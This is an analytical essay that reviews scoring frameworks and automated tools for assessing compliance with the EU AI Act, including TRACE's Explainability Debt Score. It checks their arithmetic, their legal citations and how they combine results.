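In 2020 a German group led by the engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, proposed the **VCIO scheme**, named after values, criteria, indicators and observables. It starts from a value, divides it into criteria, asks a question about each one and lists the possible answers. For the credit system, one branch might look like this:

- **Value:** transparency.
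- **Criterion:** the origin of the training data is known.
- **Indicator:** does the company document where the loan histories came from?
- **Observables:** yes, for every dataset and version; yes, for the main datasets only; no.

The assessor picks the answer that fits the evidence. The answers lead to a separate grade from A to G for each value, so poor transparency stays visible even when privacy is good. Two people who read the same file should be more likely to agree when they choose from listed answers than when they rate transparency from 1 to 5.

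The starting point is the weakness for legal purposes, because a grade of A for transparency is evidence of compliance with Article 13 only if someone has shown that the observables behind the grade match what the Article requires.

*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) follows the law more closely. It combines the seven principles of the Commission's expert group with four subjects from the AI Act: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It divides these 11 requirements into 66 assessment methods. Each method is either a **control**, which confirms that a safeguard or document exists, or a **test**, which examines what the system does. Each method targets the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

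Roughly four in five of the methods are controls, including all four for record-keeping.

The framework covers only the first three steps and gives no thresholds, scores or rule for combining results. Buscemi and colleagues accept that any mapping involves interpretation, and they don't want theirs treated as a prescriptive checklist. Their example, a system that detects cyberattacks on cars, shows why. Some entries in the table describe finished work, such as testing with simulated attacks, but others are instructions, such as "Provide a datasheet for the dataset", so a score based on the number of filled cells would give credit for work that is only planned.

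At least one link to the law is also doubtful. The framework cites Article 50(1) for a check that users can give or withhold consent, but that provision only requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

The Commission's research centre had already tried to put numbers on such links in 2021. Nativi and De Nigris (2021), in *AI Standardisation Landscape*, wanted to know how well existing technical standards fitted the draft Act. Software searched each standard for keywords from the legal requirements, and experts read the matches in context. A formula then combined five ratings into a "suitability index":

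$$S = \frac{w_1 O + w_2 G + w_3 C + w_4 T + w_5 M}{m}$$

$O$ is how far the standard makes the requirements measurable. The other ratings cover how general the standard is ($G$), whether it has procedures for checking compliance ($C$), what type of document it is ($T$) and how close it is to publication ($M$). The $w$ terms are weights, and $m$ scales the result. With some weights, a finished and widely applicable standard could score well despite having little content on the requirement. That matters less in a survey of gaps, which was the purpose here, than in a test of compliance.

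### Tools that automate the work

Several newer tools automate some of the steps. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 of the Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks that software runs before each release and during use. One check detects changes in the documents a chatbot draws on. In the paper's first case study, a company had rebuilt this collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the risks, and the chatbot's rate of invented answers had risen from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The check detected the first rebuild.

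Their treatment of vague legal terms is the most useful part. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the tool turns this into a threshold:

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the drop it will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or a standard. With a claim of 0.92, a tolerated drop of 0.05 and a floor of 0.80, the system must resist 87 per cent of the test attacks. The company records all three numbers and their sources so that an auditor can dispute them.

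The formula does reward modesty. A company that claimed only 0.83 would have to reach just 0.80.

To test the tool, Paul and Nandy compared it with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The auditors found eight problems with the chatbot in 72 hours. The tool found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 hours of human review. It also found all four problems the auditors had identified in a second system, which writes marketing texts.

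*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses a language model to assess documents instead. The company fills in a model card with 23 sections. The language model then compares each section with each relevant article of five laws and rates the pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation). The assessment takes less than two minutes and costs about three dollars.

Three lawyers independently rated 324 of these pairs. The tool's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the lawyers' median rating and were within one point of it in 94 per cent of cases. A tool that always answered 0 might also do well on the second measure, because most pairs involved little or no violation. The tool also tended to understate serious violations, which are the ones a company most needs to know about. Its ratings are based only on the company's own description, so a false model card could get an excellent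 result.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing language models at this kind of work. Its test files are excerpts of technical documentation written by a language model, because real documentation is hard to get. The benchmark is meant as a starting point and does not show that any model is ready for legal practice. A single rating of a document also leaves out the long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators that compliance professionals described in interviews for the project.

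*TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes Traccia, software that works on logs. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The paper's example is a loan-approval assistant. The software records which model ran, removes personal details such as email addresses, and adds fingerprints of the input and output. It then tags each record with an article of the Act, such as Article 12 for logs or Article 14 for human review.

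The tags make records easier to find but don't show that the records meet the requirement. For example, a record tagged "Article 14" might show a loan officer approving a recommendation two seconds after it appeared. Naik and colleagues place legal conformity outside the tool's scope.

In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), Dussert uses small language models to judge a system's individual answers, for example on whether an answer admits its limits. The tool, GovLLM, calculates a weighted score but also sets a minimum for each criterion, and a system that misses any minimum is no longer used. Dussert tested four judges on 49 annotated cases with four yes-or-no questions each. The judges agreed with the annotations between 51.5 and 69.1 per cent of the time, averaged over three orders of the questions, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

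Changing the order of the questions moved some results by 25 percentage points. The weakest judge gave reasons that matched its verdicts 93 per cent of the time, but those verdicts were usually no better than chance. All four models were small enough to run on a laptop. Stronger models may do much better, but a company would have to measure that before relying on them.

| Tool | What it examines | Result | Comparison with human judgement |
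|---|---|---|---|
| Governance-as-Code | Settings, data records and test results | 43 passes or failures | Manual audits of two systems |
| PASTA | A model card | Rating from 0 to 5 for each section and article | Three lawyers, 324 pairs |
| Traccia | Logs | Records tagged by article | A worked example, with no comparison |
| GovLLM | A system's answers | Weighted score, with a minimum for each criterion | 49 annotated cases |

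### TRACE and its Explainability Debt Score

*TRACE* (Pathak, October 2026) makes a bolder claim than any of these, that its explainability score predicted a failed audit six months ahead. It also includes a table linking the score to the AI Act.

Pathak uses the term "Explainability Debt" for decisions that a system cannot explain to the required standard. To find them, TRACE first rates the quality of each explanation. For decision $i$ and explanation method $j$, such as SHAP or LIME, the rating is

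$$Q_{ij} = 0.5\,EC_{ij} + 0.3\,CMC_i + 0.2\,TS_i$$

- **Explanation confidence (EC)** is the share of the variation in the prediction that the eight most important factors account for.
- **Cross-method consistency (CMC)** is how closely SHAP and LIME agree on the ranking of the factors, measured by a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.
- **Temporal stability (TS)** is how similar the explanations for comparable decisions remain from week to week.

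The **Explainability Debt Score (EDS)** is the share of $N$ sampled decisions for which even the best explanation falls below a threshold of 0.75:

$$\text{EDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j Q_{ij} < 0.75\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the decision fails and 0 if it passes, so a lower score is better. Six other instruments supplement the EDS. One fits a straight line to past scores to forecast when the EDS will exceed 0.25, the highest level the company accepts. Another checks every day whether all sampled decisions in a critical category meet a stricter quality threshold of 0.90. The other four check for changes in the data, survey experts on whether they accept the explanations, send cases to human reviewers and suggest repairs.

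A supervisor can ask about any refusal, so the share of refusals that a bank can explain matters more than one good explanation in a demonstration. The EDS is right to target that share, but its formula measures it poorly. In the refused loan, SHAP and LIME ranked the three factors in exactly opposite orders, which gives a consistency of −1. Even with perfect marks for the other two components, the quality is $0.5 - 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4$, so the refusal counts as debt. Yet both rankings were correct, and the credit model was a one-line formula that the applicant could check by hand.

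A bank can also lower its EDS by installing more explanation methods, because the formula counts only the best result. The formula does not measure whether the recipient understands the explanation.

### Do the figures add up?

The system in the case study screens 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. Its accuracy stayed stable at 98.46 per cent for a year, while its EDS rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Auditors then asked why the system had denied a particular transaction, and the team had no adequate answer. Pathak reports that transactions above USD 10,000 made up 12 per cent of the volume but 78 per cent of the debt.

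These numbers can't all be right. If 23 per cent of all decisions were in debt and 78 per cent of those were large transactions, then large transactions in debt made up about 18 per cent of all decisions. But large transactions of every kind made up only 12 per cent. The failure rate among them would have to be

$$\frac{0.78 \times 0.23}{0.12} \approx 1.5,$$

or 150 per cent. Pathak gives the rate as 0.62, which would account for only about a third of the debt.

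The sampling method may explain part of the inconsistency. Each weekly sample of 500 contained 60 per cent random decisions and 40 per cent drawn from large transactions, so large transactions made up about 47 per cent of it. Their failure rate would then be about 0.38, which is possible but still doesn't match 0.62. On this reading, the headline figure of 23 per cent also overstates the share of all decisions in debt, which would be about 13 per cent after correcting for the extra large transactions.

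The forecast has similar problems. Pathak reports that the EDS rose by 0.008 a week. The table below sets the published scores beside what that rate would have produced:

| Week | 1 | 13 | 26 | 39 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published EDS | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| EDS rising by 0.008 a week | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The published scores rise by about 0.0024 a week, less than a third of the reported rate of 0.008. Pathak writes that the system breached the 0.25 threshold in week 52, close to the forecast of week 50, but the published score for that week was 0.23. Neither rate produces the forecast of week 50. Starting from the score of 0.17 in week 26, the system would have reached the threshold in week 36 at the reported rate and in about week 60 at the published one.

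Pathak treats the date of the audit, week 52, as the date of the breach, but a trend in explanations can't predict when auditors will visit.

It is also unclear when these scores were calculated. Pathak writes that before the audit "nobody was measuring" the decline, but the table shows TRACE running from the first week and the company intervening in week 42. If the scores were calculated afterwards, the forecast is a line fitted to results that were already known.

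The daily check on large transactions also casts doubt on a slow and predictable decline. The check requires every sampled transaction to pass, and it still recorded a pass in week 26, when the EDS was 0.17, so nearly all the debt at that point must have come from smaller transactions. Thirteen weeks later, most of it supposedly came from large ones.

### Do the legal citations hold?

TRACE links its instruments to eight provisions of the AI Act. Five of the eight concern something else:

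| Provision | Subject given in TRACE | Subject in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(1) | Risk management system | The same |
| Article 13(1) | Transparency for interpreting outputs | The same |
| Article 13(3)(b) | Monitoring of accuracy and robustness | What the instructions for use must state about performance and limits |
| Article 14(1) | Human oversight | The same |
| Article 14(5) | Ability to override unusual outputs | Confirmation by two people of a match from remote biometric identification |
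| Article 17(1)(f) | Monitoring after sale | Procedures for managing data |
| Article 26(5) | Logging | The deployer's duty to monitor the system |
| Recital 47 | Contesting individual decisions | Safety of products such as robots and medical systems |

Other mappings get several of these right. Buscemi and colleagues cite Article 14(4) for overriding a system, Naik and colleagues cite Article 26(6) for the deployer's logs, and Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, cites Article 72 for post-market monitoring. The mistake over Recital 47 may come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, where Recital 47 did concern transparency.

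Pathak also gets the date wrong, writing that enforcement of Article 13 began on 2 August 2026, when the July amendment had already postponed the duty to December 2027. Pathak then reads Article 13 as a duty to explain individual decisions to regulators and affected people on demand. Article 13 covers what the deployer can understand, while Article 86 gives affected people the right to an explanation.

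The mapping links a questionable score to a duty that, even with the date and article corrected, probably wouldn't apply to the provider of the system in the case study. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud.

Pathak acknowledges that the study covers only one system, that the weights still need testing against real audit results, and that companies might learn to improve the score without improving their explanations. Pathak also has a commercial interest in the framework's success, since a provisional patent application covers parts of it. The EDS could still be useful as an internal warning, but the paper is not evidence that a low EDS shows compliance with Article 13.

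### Averages and minimums

A mapping can cite every provision correctly and still fail when someone combines the results. Suppose an assessor examines the software company and the bank together and gives them three scores:

- 0.95 for documentation, the average completeness of the items in the technical file;
- 0.90 for traceability, the share of sampled refusals with a complete chain of records;
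- 0.40 for explainability, the share of refused applicants who received reasons they could use.

The assessor has set a pass mark of 0.70. With equal weights, the result is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40}{3} = 0.75,$$

which is a pass. But six in ten refused applicants received no usable reasons. The law doesn't let the bank make up for this with a tidy technical file from the software company.

With perfect scores for documentation and traceability, the pair would pass even if explainability scored only 0.10. The weights can also change the result. If explainability counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the average of the original scores falls to 0.66 and the pair fails, although nothing about the loans has changed.

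Some designers use a geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily:

$$\sqrt[3]{0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.40} \approx 0.699$$

That is just below the pass mark. If the company improves its documentation score from 0.95 to 0.96, the result rises to 0.702 and the assessment becomes a pass, even though the explanations given to applicants have not improved.

Requiring a minimum for each duty avoids this. With a minimum of 0.70, the explainability score fails regardless of the other two. GovLLM works this way, and Mavračić requires every policy card (a machine-readable list of what an AI agent may do) to contain at least one measure whose failure is critical on its own. A minimum for each duty fits the law better because the duties are separate and apply at the same time.

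Requiring a minimum score for every duty can fail compliant systems because of measurement error. Suppose a system meets 20 duties and each measurement is correct 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the system has only a 36 per cent chance ($0.95^{20}$) of passing all 20, so a strict rule would wrongly fail nearly two-thirds of such systems. A failed minimum should therefore lead to a closer look at that duty rather than an immediate finding of breach.

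Averaging is still reasonable within a single duty. If five reviewers rate the same refusal letter, the average of their ratings is more reliable than any one rating. An assessor could average the reviewers' ratings for explainability and then require explainability, traceability and documentation to pass separately.

### Testing a mapping

Apart from the rule against offsetting, a mapping has to pass five tests before its score counts as evidence.

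**A mapping must cite the right provision, and that provision must apply.** The second case in Paul and Nandy shows how easily a careful project can get this wrong. They classify the marketing system as limited-risk, so it has transparency duties under Article 50 but not the high-risk duties. Yet three of its four "failures" concern Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. The problems may be real, but they aren't breaches of those Articles. The paper also gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties. A mapping should quote the words it relies on and give the date of the legal text, so that someone can review it when the law changes.

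**The score must concern the right object.** A legal duty may apply to an organisation, a model, a system or a single decision, and evidence about one often reveals little about another:

| Object | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the credit model works |
| Model | Model card | What threshold the bank applies |
| System | Technical documentation and tests | Whether a particular applicant received reasons |
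| Decision | One applicant's log and refusal letter | Whether other applicants were treated the same way |

The mapping also depends on the people involved, so IEEE 7001 has separate levels for each group. A related subject is not enough for the mapping to hold, as the looser pairs in the NIST–ISO crosswalk show.

**Someone must be able to justify the threshold.** The justification might come from the text of the law, the harm a failure causes or the known error of the measurement. For a duty owed to each person, any threshold below 100 per cent means accepting some failures. If the bank refused 10,000 applicants a year, TRACE's limit of 0.25 would allow up to 2,500 of them to go without an adequate explanation. Pathak reports that compliance staff, lawyers, engineers and managers spent four weeks agreeing on the thresholds for explanation quality. That process is sensible, but the paper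 doesn't explain why a quarter of decisions may fall short.

**The company must not be able to get a better score without improving what the score measures.** A bank could lower its EDS by sending difficult applications to loan officers, which might help applicants, but it could also do so by leaving those applications out of the sample, which would help nobody. The simplest protection is for an outsider to draw the sample and check some results by hand. Keeping some test questions secret and changing them regularly also helps.

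**Someone must have compared the score with the results of real audits.** This is the hardest condition to meet, and none of these tools meets it. Paul and Nandy come closest, but both systems in their study had problems, so the study can't show how often the tool raises false alarms or how often a system that passes all 43 checks breaks the law.

Auditors would need to examine a fair number of systems to find out how often those that pass still breach the requirement. If they examined 30 systems that had passed and found no breaches, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For the high-risk duties, these audits can't begin until December 2027.

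Audit results are an imperfect standard for judging a score. The State Comptroller's review of New York City's hiring law found that the city had missed most of the potential violations, so a score that perfectly matched the city's findings would have missed them too.

### The case for scoring anyway

Human review is slower than PASTA, costs more and isn't fully consistent either. The three lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took almost nine hours each on average to rate 324 pairs, at USD 50 an hour, or about USD 1,300 in total. Their agreement on violations was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. PASTA covers more than 2,000 pairs for three dollars, so a small company that can't afford a lawyer for every update could run it each time.

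The strongest argument for automatic checks is probably that they can be repeated often. They can catch a change the same day, as happened when the chatbot's documents changed, while an auditor who visits once a year may miss one that lasts three weeks. This works even if the level of the score has no legal meaning. If traceability falls from 0.98 to 0.90 after a software update, the engineers know to check that update.

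Scores also help a supervisor decide which technical files to read first. An authority responsible for 500 credit systems can't read every file closely, but it can start with those missing the most records. Mistakes in the scores matter less here because a person still reads the file before making a decision. The authority should also check some files at random, or companies will learn that a good score lets them avoid inspection.

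Writing down a formula also exposes choices that an expert might otherwise make without stating them. Readers could check TRACE's arithmetic only because Pathak published the weights, thresholds and weekly results. An auditor's statement that a system's explanations were "broadly adequate" would have given a critic much less to check.

A bank that wants these benefits can report each score separately, with the count behind it. For example, it could report that 600 of the 1,000 refused applicants in the sample received no reasons they could use. A supervisor could investigate that finding and the bank could fix the problem, but neither could identify it from an overall score of 0.75.
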